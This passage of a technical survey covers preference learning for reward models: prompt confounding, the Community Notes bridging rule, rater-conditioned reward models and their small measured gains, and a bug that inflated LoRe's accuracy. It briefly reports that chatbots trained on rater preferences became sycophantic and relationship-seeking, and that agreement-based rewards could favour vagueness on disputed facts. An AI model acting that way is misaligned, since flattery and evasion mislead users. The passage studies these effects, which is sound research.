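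Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this as a causal inference problem. If doctors give a new drug mainly to healthier patients, a simple comparison of outcomes mixes the drug's effect with the effect of the patients' better health. In preference data, the "treatment" is a prompt with two responses and the "outcome" is the rater's choice. Anything about the rater that affects both the prompt they write and the response they prefer is a confounder.

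Their example is a population of medical experts and other users. Experts ask more niche questions, which produce responses full of jargon, and they also prefer such responses. Suppose, for illustration, that experts are 20% of raters but write 90% of the niche questions, and that they value technical detail at $+1$ while everyone else values it at $-1$. The average value of technical detail is then $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ over the comparisons on niche questions, but $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ over raters.

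Which average is better depends on how the developer will use the score. If experts will keep asking nearly all the niche questions, 0.8 describes the people who will read the answers. If the score should represent the whole population's judgement, 0.8 has the wrong sign.

A developer who knows which raters are experts can correct the average by weighting each non-expert comparison by $0.8/0.1 = 8$ and each expert comparison by $0.2/0.9 = 0.22$. This works only if some non-experts asked niche questions. Researchers in causal inference call this condition overlap, meaning that every kind of rater must have some chance of judging every kind of material. Without overlap, the model has to extrapolate non-experts' preferences from their choices on other topics.

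Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how badly such guesses fail. They used the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF and added synthetic labels for which reply in each pair is better under the other objective. They varied how often a rater's objective matched the type of prompt in the training data. When it always matched, three reward models all did well on new matching pairs but correctly predicted fewer than 55% of choices on mismatched ones, such as when a rater who prioritizes helpfulness chooses between replies to a harmful request. Accuracy on mismatched pairs rose as the training data included more of them.

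The results also depended on the model's design. The simplest model took the objective as input together with the text, much as a model takes a rater's ID in the prompt. A second model did clearly better by computing features from the text alone and applying a separate output head for each objective. Low-rank rewards have the same structure, since their features do not depend on the rater, which is a reason to prefer them when raters write their own prompts. A third model added an adversary, a small network trained to predict the objective from the features, and training favored features that made this prediction fail. The adversary helped most when confounding was strong, but it could not make up for a complete lack of overlap.

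The adversary could also remove too much. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the ideal length of a response depends on whether the task is a summary or a story. If one group of raters mostly asks for stories, features that conceal the group may also conceal the task. The experiment gave the models another advantage by providing each rater's true objective, whereas a rater tag only identifies the rater.

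Even a reward that everyone shares is hard to learn when two qualities usually occur together. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following. On test pairs where the two qualities tended to conflict, models were 64.5% accurate when the qualities were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% accurate when their correlation was 0.9. Similarly, if accurate replies in the training data are usually flattering too, it is hard for a model to learn which quality the raters were choosing.

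The most direct remedy is to assign prompts to raters at random. Community Alignment comes closer to this than PRISM because it includes prompts that many people judged.

### How Community Notes fixes the split

X's Community Notes applies a rule for the shared component on a very large scale, although it scores short factual notes and doesn't train a reward model. Users write notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate each note Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

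Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method under the system's original name. It predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- $i_u$ is the user's leniency.
- $i_n$ is the note's own score, which plays the part of the shared component.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the user and the note, each a single number. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

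Nobody tells the system what the viewpoints are. It estimates all the numbers from the ratings by minimising

$$\sum_{u,n}(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2 + 0.15\Big(\mu^2+\sum_u i_u^2+\sum_n i_n^2\Big) + 0.03\Big(\sum_u f_u^2+\sum_n f_n^2\Big)$$

The penalty on the intercepts ($\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$) is five times the penalty on the viewpoints, so the fit attributes agreement to a shared viewpoint where possible. In the 2022 version, X displayed notes whose $i_n$ was at least 0.40.

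For example, suppose one note has 100 ratings. Half the users in the system have a viewpoint of $+1$ and half have $-1$, and $\mu + i_u$ is 0.5 for everyone. A Helpful rating then leaves 0.5 for the other terms to fit, and a Not Helpful rating leaves $-0.5$.

| Ratings of the note | Share Helpful | $i_n$ | $f_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Helpful, all from the $+1$ side | 100% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 80 Helpful from the $+1$ side, 20 Not Helpful from the $-1$ side | 80% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
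| 50 Helpful from each side | 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

In the first row, any $i_n$ and $f_n$ that add up to about 0.5 fit the ratings, and the penalty is lowest when $f_n$ is five times $i_n$. If the two penalties were swapped, $i_n$ would be 0.42 and X would display a note that only one side had endorsed. In the last row, both sides liked the note, which viewpoint can't explain, so the note's own score, $i_n$, has to account for the ratings.

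Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one. But the penalties also determine how each prediction is split between the components. The predictions alone can't determine this, because $c$ can be moved from one component to the other by subtracting $t$ from every user's viewpoint and adding $t f_n$ to every note's score, which leaves all predictions unchanged. Suppose the three flattery raters have viewpoints of $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$, and a flattering note has $f_n = 1$ and a score of 0. Lowering each viewpoint by $1/3$ raises the note's score to $1/3$, which is the equal-weight average.

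A heavy penalty on scores pushes the result towards 0, and a heavy penalty on users' viewpoints pushes it towards $1/3$. For this single note, with $f_n$ held at 1, the actual penalties give 0.125 and equal penalties would give 0.25. Community Notes therefore falls between averaging raters and balancing camps, at a point set by the penalties.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered the same ambiguity in *Auditing the Auditors*. They proved that the method can recover each note's true helpfulness when raters report honestly, but only by assuming that the average user viewpoint is already known.

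### Whether the score tracks accuracy

The first evidence came from a December 2021 survey in which Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter showed people potentially misleading posts with or without a note. Notes chosen by the new method made people 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the previous rule, which required 84% Helpful ratings. The 41% may be too high because the researchers had used this survey to select their method. A second survey in April 2022, with new notes, found a 26% reduction and no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

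These surveys show that the notes changed beliefs. The surveys are weaker evidence that the notes were accurate, because a persuasive false note would also have made people agree less with the post.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, tested accuracy more directly, using posts that people had asked X's chatbot Grok to check. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Part of the gap arose before rating, because users were more likely to write critical notes on false posts. Among posts with a critical note, X displayed one on 27.5% of the false posts and 15.5% of the true ones, so notes on false posts were also more likely to pass the rating stage.

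Grok's verdicts are an imperfect standard. Wack and Warren cite a test in which an earlier version agreed with professional fact-checkers 58% of the time, although the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59% of the time. Some notes on true posts may also have been justified, since more than a third of those displayed addressed matters such as framing or missing context and did not dispute the main claim.

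Agreement between camps does not remove errors that both make. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) compared human ratings of health notes with an automated procedure that checks relevance and correctness before helpfulness. The procedure disagreed with 5.5% of Not Helpful ratings, but for notes rated Helpful by people, it disagreed with 11.7% on relevance and 14.0% on correctness. Some of those notes cited sources that had little to do with their claims. The researchers suspect that raters often reward fluent writing over accuracy. If so, fluency stays in the score because both camps like it, as with flattery in the last column of the earlier table.

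A much more common problem is that X displays no note at all. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, studied 1.9 million notes. Of those that called a post misleading, 12% reached Helpful status, 3% reached Not Helpful status, and 85% remained undecided. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of election notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same period. The rate was also lower for election notes in Britain, France and Germany. Of notes about scams and impersonation, 39% reached Helpful status.

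Low rates do not show that the election notes were worse. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a viral false rumour from June 2026 that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. Contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but X displayed none of them because raters could not agree on facts that anyone could check. The method treats a dispute over facts like a dispute over taste when raters split into their usual camps.

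Some notes also fail because too few people rate them. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, asked 382 people how hard it would be to check the claims in about 2,250 posts on vaccines. Notes on claims that seemed harder to check were less likely to reach Helpful status. They argue that raters avoid the work of checking, which would mean the most plausible falsehoods are corrected least.

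### Agreement that changes once it counts

A Community Note's score can change after X displays the note. Of the 43,782 displayed notes tracked in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), 30.2% later lost Helpful status and disappeared. After a note appeared, raters who usually agreed with its author gave it more support, and those who usually disagreed gave it more negative ratings. The people who happened to rate a note early did not always represent those who rated it later.

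Rewards for agreement can distort the ratings too. In September 2022 the platform began tying users' right to write notes to how often their ratings matched the final outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after the change and found that users on the minority side moved closer to the centre. Their average distance from zero fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 users active in both periods, the correlation between shared viewpoint and rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity, in which people rate as they expect the majority to.

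Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, found an earlier shift of the same kind. The estimated viewpoints became less polarised in the months after March 2022, when the method in *Birdwatch* replaced majority voting. Their more hopeful explanation is that the new rule may have encouraged people to judge notes across political lines.

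Neither study can distinguish between these explanations, because other things also changed between the periods they compare. Evidence that the notes had improved would have favoured the hopeful explanation. Bertani and colleagues had ten people judge 160 notes without using the platform's ratings. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.155$).

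Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to users whose ratings are predictable once the model has accounted for their leniency and viewpoint, whether or not they agree with the majority. This reduced the average prediction error on later ratings by about 6%. Users no longer gain weight directly by agreeing with the majority, but someone who is consistently wrong would keep their influence.

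### A second line of division

Balancing camps requires deciding which camps to balance. Community Notes gives each user one viewpoint number, so it can represent only one division. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared that number with which politicians users follow on X and found that it matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied. In the United States, this is the divide between left and right.

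Giving political camps equal weight can still leave the shared score unbalanced across another division among raters. Suppose each camp has three raters, two who like flattery (+1) and one who dislikes it (−1). Each camp then gives flattery an average of $1/3$, so weighting the camps equally leaves $1/3$ in the shared score. Giving equal weight to those who like flattery and those who dislike it would give 0.

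Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, looked for a second division in the public data. Wojcik and colleagues had used a single viewpoint number because a second barely improved predictions on their small dataset. With far more ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second number helped considerably and a third hardly at all:

| Viewpoint numbers per user | Error on held-out ratings |
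|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

They then removed all notes about COVID and Ukraine, estimated each user's two numbers from the remaining notes, and used them to predict ratings on the removed notes. The second number improved those predictions more than the first did, so it seems to describe something about the users and not just the topics they rate.

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second division as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Notes on COVID and Ukraine have the most extreme average positions on it, while notes on immigration, the most politically divisive topic, are near the middle. The interpretation is plausible but uncertain, because they had no direct measure of trust and part of the division may reflect region or language. The axes also have the same rotation problem as the features in a low-rank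 reward, so the researchers had to fix their direction by convention, with the first axis pointing along the largest source of disagreement.

How much a note divided people on the second axis strongly predicted whether X displayed it. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided people politically, X displayed 71.5% of the least divisive fifth on the second axis and 11.7% of the most divisive fifth.

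A two-axis model would not help these notes under the current rule. Among all notes that barely divided people politically, those most divisive on the second axis scored an average of 0.581 in a one-axis model and 0.563 in a two-axis model. The second axis explains who supports such a note but does not make the note more widely liked. X could require agreement across both divisions, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is looser, but more data would not settle which is better.

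### What carries over to reward models

The formula itself transfers easily. A reward model could use

$$r_u(x,y) = s(x,y) + f_u\cdot\phi(x,y)$$

where a network computes both $s$ and the features $\phi$ from the text. The terms $\mu$ and $i_u$ cancel in a comparison. The result is a low-rank reward with one extra feature that has a weight of 1 for every rater. A heavier penalty on the size of $s$ than on $f_u$ and $\phi$ would push one-sided preferences out of the shared component, as it does for notes. Held-out comparisons can guide the number of features, as they do the number of types in a mixture.

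Chatbot preference data is less favourable than note ratings. The median note in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data had 26 ratings, and $i_n$ is estimated separately for each note from its own ratings. A chatbot response may have a single rating, from the person who wrote the prompt. The reward model then has to infer agreement between camps from their choices on different responses, and prompt confounding is most harmful in this case. If only religious raters ask for prayers, the data contains no evidence that secular raters would accept one in reply to the same request. Before adopting this kind of rule, a developer should have raters from different camps judge a common set of responses.

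Company raters may also face the pressure to conform that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe. If their pay or future work depends on agreeing with the majority, agreement is weaker evidence of a shared judgement.

Reward models also differ from Community Notes in that they have to score every response, whereas Community Notes can leave most notes undecided. Reinforcement learning then favours the highest-scoring responses. Suppose a user asks whether the Los Angeles candidate really received no votes. If raters split along political lines, a correct answer gets little credit from the shared component, and a vague answer that offends nobody may score higher. Training on that score would teach the chatbot to be vague about disputed facts. A developer can reduce this risk by scoring factual claims against evidence and using agreement between camps only for qualities that evidence cannot settle,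 such as tone.

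## What rater conditioning adds in measured accuracy

A model that has learned how raters differ should predict each rater's unseen choices better than a pooled model does. The usual measure is held-out pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Conditioning on the rater often adds ten percentage points or more with synthetic raters, but it has usually added between zero and four with real raters.

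### Labelers the model had not seen

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. It also included an early test of whether a pooled reward model works for people who did not help train it. The researchers split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until they had held out each group once. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by held-out labelers.

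Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to new people. But the 2.8-point drop doesn't measure how much individual labelers differ, because a pooled model also gives everyone in the training groups the same scores. Two training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a perfect pooled model, which always picks the response most labelers prefer, would correctly predict between 72.6% and 83.6% of individual choices, depending on how the disagreement is spread over pairs of responses. Any pooled model would get at least 16% of choices wrong, and we can't tell from the agreement rate how many of those choices reflected differences in taste and how many were mistakes by the labelers.

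The training labelers were also more alike than the public. All of the about 40 labelers had passed a screening test, followed detailed instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues measured how much raters disagreed in three datasets before comparing methods on them. The last column below gives how often each rater agreed with the majority vote.

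| Dataset | Raters | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 synthetic | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Each of the eight methods was trained on up to 50,000 comparisons from P-SOUPS, 100,000 from PersonalLLM and 35,000 from TL;DR. One of them, group preference optimization, is a network that predicts a rater's new choices from embeddings of their past ones.

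| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Pooled | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Rater tag in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Similar past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Variational | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Group preference optimization | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Separate model for each rater | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Rater vectors | 86% | 88% | 68% |

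Rater vectors beat the pooled model by 37 points on P-SOUPS and 14 on PersonalLLM, but by only four on TL;DR, the only dataset whose raters are real people. On TL;DR, training a separate model for each rater did slightly worse than pooling, and a reward model not trained on these raters' data did slightly better. The published table gives no margins of error, and Dong and colleagues describe all the methods except retrieval as comparable on TL;DR.

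Rater disagreement explains part of this. The five people agreed with the majority on about 84% of pairs, so a pooled model that always predicted the majority correctly would be right about 84% of the time. That figure is slightly too high because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. The pooled model reached 64%, so more than half of its errors came from failing to predict what most raters wanted, and knowing who the rater is does little to fix that.

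On P-SOUPS, the accuracy of rater vectors rose from 55% to 86% as the training set grew from 1,000 comparisons to 50,000. The data therefore contained the information needed to predict raters' preferences, and rater tags failed because the network given the tags did not learn to use it.

### The minority rater

One PersonalLLM rater, user 8, agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled model predicted 35% of this rater's choices correctly, which is worse than chance. Rater vectors, the best method on average, reached 57%. A separate model reached 71%. Group preference optimization reached 81% but fell below 50% for two of the other raters. An average over raters can hide failures like these, so developers should also report accuracy for each rater.

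For each of the eight raters, the variational method had the same accuracy as the pooled model to the nearest percentage point, which is the result posterior collapse would produce.

User 8 is an existing reward model, and its disagreement with the other seven may reflect worse judgments of quality rather than a minority taste worth protecting.

### Losses on safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues started from a reward model that did well on RewardBench's safety and reasoning tests, and trained it further on each dataset. They report that personalisation can reduce these scores by up to 20%, and call the loss a "personalization tax".

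| Training | P-SOUPS: safety | P-SOUPS: reasoning | PersonalLLM: safety | PersonalLLM: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| Pooled | 70% | 58% | 83% | 75% |
| Separate model for each rater | 82% | 77% | 88% | 83% |

The name is misleading, because the pooled model's scores fell more than the personalised models' scores on both datasets. The drop seems to come from further training on this data, whether or not the model is conditioned on the rater's identity. On TL;DR, the separate models' scores did not fall on either test. A developer should still check safety after training on personal preferences, but these results don't suggest that pooling the same data would be safer.

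### Switching off the rater-specific component

Comparing a pooled model with a rater-conditioned one can mislead, since the two usually differ in more than their use of the rater tag. Eldagla and colleagues reduced this problem by training one model with a shared and a rater-specific component, then removing the rater-specific component and measuring the loss in accuracy.

Their method, reward basis decomposition, starts with a low-rank reward. A frozen reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, $e(x,y)$, and a learned matrix $V$ combines these into a few features. Each rater's weights on the features are then split in two:

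$$w_u=\bar w+\delta_u,\qquad r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u)$$

In the earlier example, rater 17 had weights of $(3,1)$ on religious language and advice, and rater 42 had $(-1,1)$. Their differences from the shared weights $\bar w=(1,1)$ are $\delta_{17}=(2,0)$ and $\delta_{42}=(-2,0)$. If both differences are set to zero, the two raters have the same reward, which is equal for the faith and secular replies.

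If $\Delta$ is the difference in $e$ between the chosen and rejected response, $\mathcal D_u$ is rater $u$'s set of comparisons, $|\mathcal D|$ is the total number of comparisons and $N$ is the number of raters, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_u\sum_{\Delta\in\mathcal D_u}\ln\sigma\big(\Delta^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u)\big)+\lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_\delta}{N}\sum_u\lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2$$

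The two penalties determine how the reward is split between shared and rater-specific parts. At the minimum, the average of $V\delta_u$ over raters equals $V\bar w$ multiplied by $\lambda_{\text{pop}}/\lambda_\delta$. Eldagla and colleagues used validation data to choose $\lambda_{\text{pop}} = 0.01$ and $\lambda_\delta = 10$. The ratio is therefore 0.001, so the shared direction is almost exactly the equal-weight average of the raters' fitted directions. Prolific raters still have more influence on it, as they usually do when the rater-specific penalty is strong.

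The experiments covered 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each, and 1,029 raters from PRISM, with a median of 15. On Community Alignment, the frozen reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices and the full split model 67.0%. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so all of the three-point improvement came from the shared component. A real gain of even half a point from the $\delta_u$ terms would have stood out from the variation between runs.

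They found the same with a simpler comparison, in which they scored each person's held-out pairs using that person's own direction and then using a random other person's. The two directions were about equally accurate on both datasets.

New raters did not benefit either. The researchers fitted $V$ and $\bar w$ on 140 raters, then kept those parameters fixed and learned only $\delta_u$ for the 60 new raters.

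| Pairs from each new rater | Shared component only | With fitted $\delta_u$ | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Fitting a new rater from five pairs made predictions less accurate on average, but accuracy varied across the three runs by as much as the average drop. The shared component alone beat the frozen model by 2.9 points on these unseen raters, about the same gain as on its training raters.

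### Was the shared component better than a pooled fit?

Splitting the reward seems to have produced a better shared score, based on one comparison in the paper. An ordinary logistic regression that fits one direction to everyone's choices correctly predicted 57.6% of held-out choices on PRISM and 64.9% on Community Alignment. On the same data split, the shared component correctly predicted 63.3% and 70.5%.

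The fitted $\delta_u$ were so small that every rater's direction was nearly the same as the shared one, so the rater terms could not have made the common judgement much cleaner by absorbing people's quirks. The split model also had penalties and a stopping rule to prevent overfitting, which is a danger when fitting 4,096 numbers. On PRISM the logistic regression did worse than the frozen model it was built on, as an overfitted model would. A fair test would give the pooled fit the same penalties and stopping rule.

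The shared component seems to have learned something common to the raters within a dataset. When the researchers split 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a direction to each, the first half's direction predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own direction. The component generalized less well across datasets. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, below the frozen model's 63.6%. If the component captured a judgement that any careful rater would endorse, it should have transferred better, though the kinds of prompt and response also differed between the datasets.

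### Planted preferences

Finding no individual preferences could mean that they are absent or that the method can't detect them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested the method on data where they knew whether individual preferences were present.

The first test used the 60 synthetic raters mentioned earlier, who had positive and negative weights on stylistic concepts. All 60 judged the same pool of 1,200 responses, so a model could not succeed just by recognising which response had been written for which rater. In one run, a single direction for all raters correctly predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each rater's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a rater's own direction was 40 points more accurate than another rater's, whereas the difference for real people was roughly zero.

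They also planted a preference in the PRISM data. They picked one direction in the embeddings, removed the existing preference along it, and added one that was positive for half the raters and negative for the rest. With 15 pairs per rater, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. PRISM's small number of pairs per person is therefore enough to detect some individual preferences.

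The planted preferences were very strong, though. A vector of 4,096 numbers typically has a component of about 1/64 of its length along a random direction. The weaker of the two planted signals was half the median length, about 32 times that. The researchers reported no results for signals between this strength and zero, so we don't know how weak a preference must be for the method to miss it.

### The LoRe formatting fault

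Eldagla and colleagues also reran LoRe using its public code. That code had produced held-out accuracy of about 98%. With the data formatted correctly, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the frozen reward model.

The fault was in a preprocessing step that stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a Python list. Rejected responses therefore reached the model in square brackets and quotation marks, as in `['Remember that healing takes time']`. The model could identify the chosen response every time from this formatting alone. Testing on held-out data didn't expose the problem because the test pairs were formatted the same way.

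The code's second error was in how it constrained LoRe's features. LoRe keeps them close to the direction that an existing reward model uses for scoring, but the code took this direction from the wrong layer. Eldagla and colleagues fixed both errors before comparing methods. On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe mostly memorised its training data, predicting 99.5% of training choices correctly but only 61% of held-out ones, three points below the frozen model.

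Developers could have caught the formatting fault by shuffling the rater tags between people and training the model again. If a model still reaches 98% with the wrong tags, its accuracy does not depend on the rater's identity.

### Limits of the null result

All the embeddings came from one frozen reward model, which had learned to give each response the same score for every rater. Its training may have discarded features that distinguish raters, and no choice of $V$ could recover them. Barreto and colleagues suspected the same problem when features from their pooled model adapted poorly to new raters. The planted preferences don't rule this out, because the researchers defined them as directions in the same embeddings.

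The reward is also linear in the embeddings. For example, a rater might want religious language in replies about grief but find it irritating everywhere else. One fixed direction can represent this preference only if the embeddings already encode a feature close to "religious language in a reply about grief".

Another possible explanation is too little data per person. The researchers found no gain among the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs, or among the 37 with at least 250. But several pairs can come from the same turn of a conversation and share a chosen response, so 200 pairs contain less information than 200 separate judgements. Dong and colleagues' TL;DR raters averaged thousands of comparisons each.

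The penalty on $\delta_u$ might have suppressed real differences, so Eldagla and colleagues tried nine strengths, including zero, and found no gain at any of them. The run at zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rater terms may never have been fully trained. Without that penalty, and with $\lambda_{\text{pop}}$ still positive, the loss is lowest when $\bar w$ contributes nothing and the rater terms produce the entire reward. At that minimum, removing the rater terms would reduce accuracy to chance. Removing them hardly changed accuracy, so training must have stopped well before the minimum.

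Eldagla and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to what this method can recover from this data. The method would almost certainly have detected strong, simple differences in taste like the planted ones, but it might have missed weaker or more situational ones.

### Other tests with real raters

Other researchers have found small gains with real people. The table shows their results alongside those above. For Eldagla and colleagues, the column without rater information gives the accuracy of the shared component alone.

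| Test | Without rater information | With it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, TL;DR | 60.3% | 61.7% | +1.4 |
| Dong and colleagues, TL;DR | 64% | 68% | +4 |
| Cai and colleagues, TL;DR | 67.8% | 68.8% | +1.0 |
| Nam and colleagues, PRISM | 59.8% | 62.9% | +3.1 |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | 60.1% | 61.8% | +1.7 |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 67.0% | 67.0% | 0.0 |

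The positive results are probably not all chance, since they come from different teams and methods. But most come from papers that introduce the best-performing method, and training that improves predictions for all raters could explain some of the gains, as it may have in Li and colleagues' results. None of these papers measures what the rater-specific component contributes by removing it from a trained model. PEBS, which adjusts for each rater's use of the scale, improved predicted PRISM ratings but left pairwise accuracy unchanged.

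*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports a larger gain on PRISM, but the researchers could not use the original data directly. Their method needs several people to judge the same prompts, and PRISM participants wrote their own.

Pooling did especially well in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). The study selected 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and about 720 PRISM participants, and kept only pairs on which automated judges disagreed. Pooled reward models were 68–71% accurate on Chatbot Arena and 62–64% on PRISM, depending on their size. Three earlier personalised methods, including the variational one, reached 54–61% and 54–58%. The comparison favoured pooling because the pooled models trained on the full datasets and not just the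 selected pairs, but a developer with plenty of data from the same source would have that advantage too.

Ryan and colleagues' own method has a language model write a short description of each user from their past choices. The descriptions helped most when the judge was a language model with no training on the task, raising accuracy by up to 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena. Adding them to the trained reward models, with or without examples of past choices, changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.4 points, well within the margins of error. The descriptions may have helped the untrained judge partly by providing information about users in general, which a trained model already has.

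### Asking the same people again

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation on the people it was meant for. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned and each talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first had learned a vector for each participant from their PRISM ratings, using Li and colleagues' method adapted to train the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model. The second had trained on everyone's pooled ratings. The third was the original model, and the fourth received a written description of the participant.

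Participants preferred both chatbots trained on PRISM to the other two, but the personalised one did only marginally better than the pooled one. Preferences may have changed in two years, which would reduce the benefit of personalisation. Kirk and colleagues point out that the pooled chatbot may also have adapted to people through the prompts they wrote.

In a repeat of the experiment, GPT-4o played each participant. The simulated participants ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as the real participants, but predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own repeated answers did. This is a problem for research on rater conditioning, which depends on individual judgements and has reported its largest gains on synthetic raters.

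### Personalized RewardBench

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, argue that reward models could still gain a lot from knowing the user. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different person, with a list of what that person wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these requirements and deliberately wrote another that didn't. The best reward model tested, which saw only the question and the two responses, picked the right one 72–76% of the time, depending on the topic. Gemini 3 Flash was right 98–99% of the time when given the list of requirements.

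Ma and colleagues attribute the difference of more than 20 points to personal preferences. A rater-conditioned model could not gain that much, because it would have to infer the requirements from the person's history. They also tested models given a profile based on each user's past questions. With an 8-billion-parameter language model as the base, profiles improved 12 of 15 results, by up to 7.4 points. With a 3-billion-parameter base, profiles improved only 5 of 15, and a simple pooled model without them was the most accurate in every topic.

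A language model wrote each pair of responses in this benchmark to differ on the listed requirements, and it could tell them apart when given the list. Nobody chose between the responses. The preferred responses were also somewhat better in general quality, with human annotators scoring them 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6. The benchmark can test whether a model applies a person's stated requirements, but it does not measure how much real raters' choices depend on who they are.

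Pairwise accuracy can poorly predict a reward model's usefulness. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, then had another language model check the picks against the user's requirements. The reward model with the lowest pairwise accuracy made the second-best picks. Across the six, the rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the picks was only 0.26.

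### Predicting a choice and judging a response

Held-out accuracy measures how often a model predicts raters' choices, including choices that rest on a false belief, such as the belief that people grieve in five stages. Even a large gain in accuracy would therefore not show that the model had become better at identifying good responses.

Kirk and colleagues found evidence of this problem in their participants' conversations. Training on PRISM ratings made chatbots more sycophantic, more verbose and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, so a model that predicts their ratings well will score these traits highly. Some participants might endorse the friendlier chatbot on reflection, but few careful raters would want a chatbot to agree with them when they are wrong.

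Eldagla and colleagues compared their shared component with directions for eleven concepts, such as confidence and factuality, to see what it had learned. After they removed its overlap with the frozen reward model, it still aligned detectably with confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting, but not with factuality. The evidence is weak, because all the alignments were small and the concept directions changed when a different language model wrote the examples. Still, it fits the worry that raters who agree may be agreeing about how a response sounds.

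None of these experiments tested whether splitting a reward brings the shared component closer to what careful raters would endorse. Researchers would need a different test set to find out, such as comparisons that experts had checked, or that raters had discussed and then judged again alone. They could then compare the shared component with an equally well-regularised pooled model on that set.

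## Choosing whose judgement the trained reward should represent

A rater-conditioned reward model computes $r(x,y,u)$, so someone must set the rater input $u$ before it can score a response. A developer who wants to train one chatbot, or pick the better of two replies, has to decide whose judgement the score should represent, however accurate the model's predictions are. Liu and colleagues list an average reward, a subgroup's reward, a personal reward and a robust aggregate as possible targets, and regard the choice between them as the central statistical problem when raters differ.

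### The same two replies under each option

Suppose one reply to the grieving user offers a prayer and the other describes grief as passing through five fixed stages. Rater 17 is religious, rater 42 is not, rater 5 mainly likes advice, and the counsellor knows that the evidence for the stages is poor. The model has learned the rewards below.

| | Comparisons made | Faith reply | Stages reply |
|---|---|---|---|
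| Rater 17 | 200 | 3 | 1 |
| Rater 42 | 20 | −1 | 2 |
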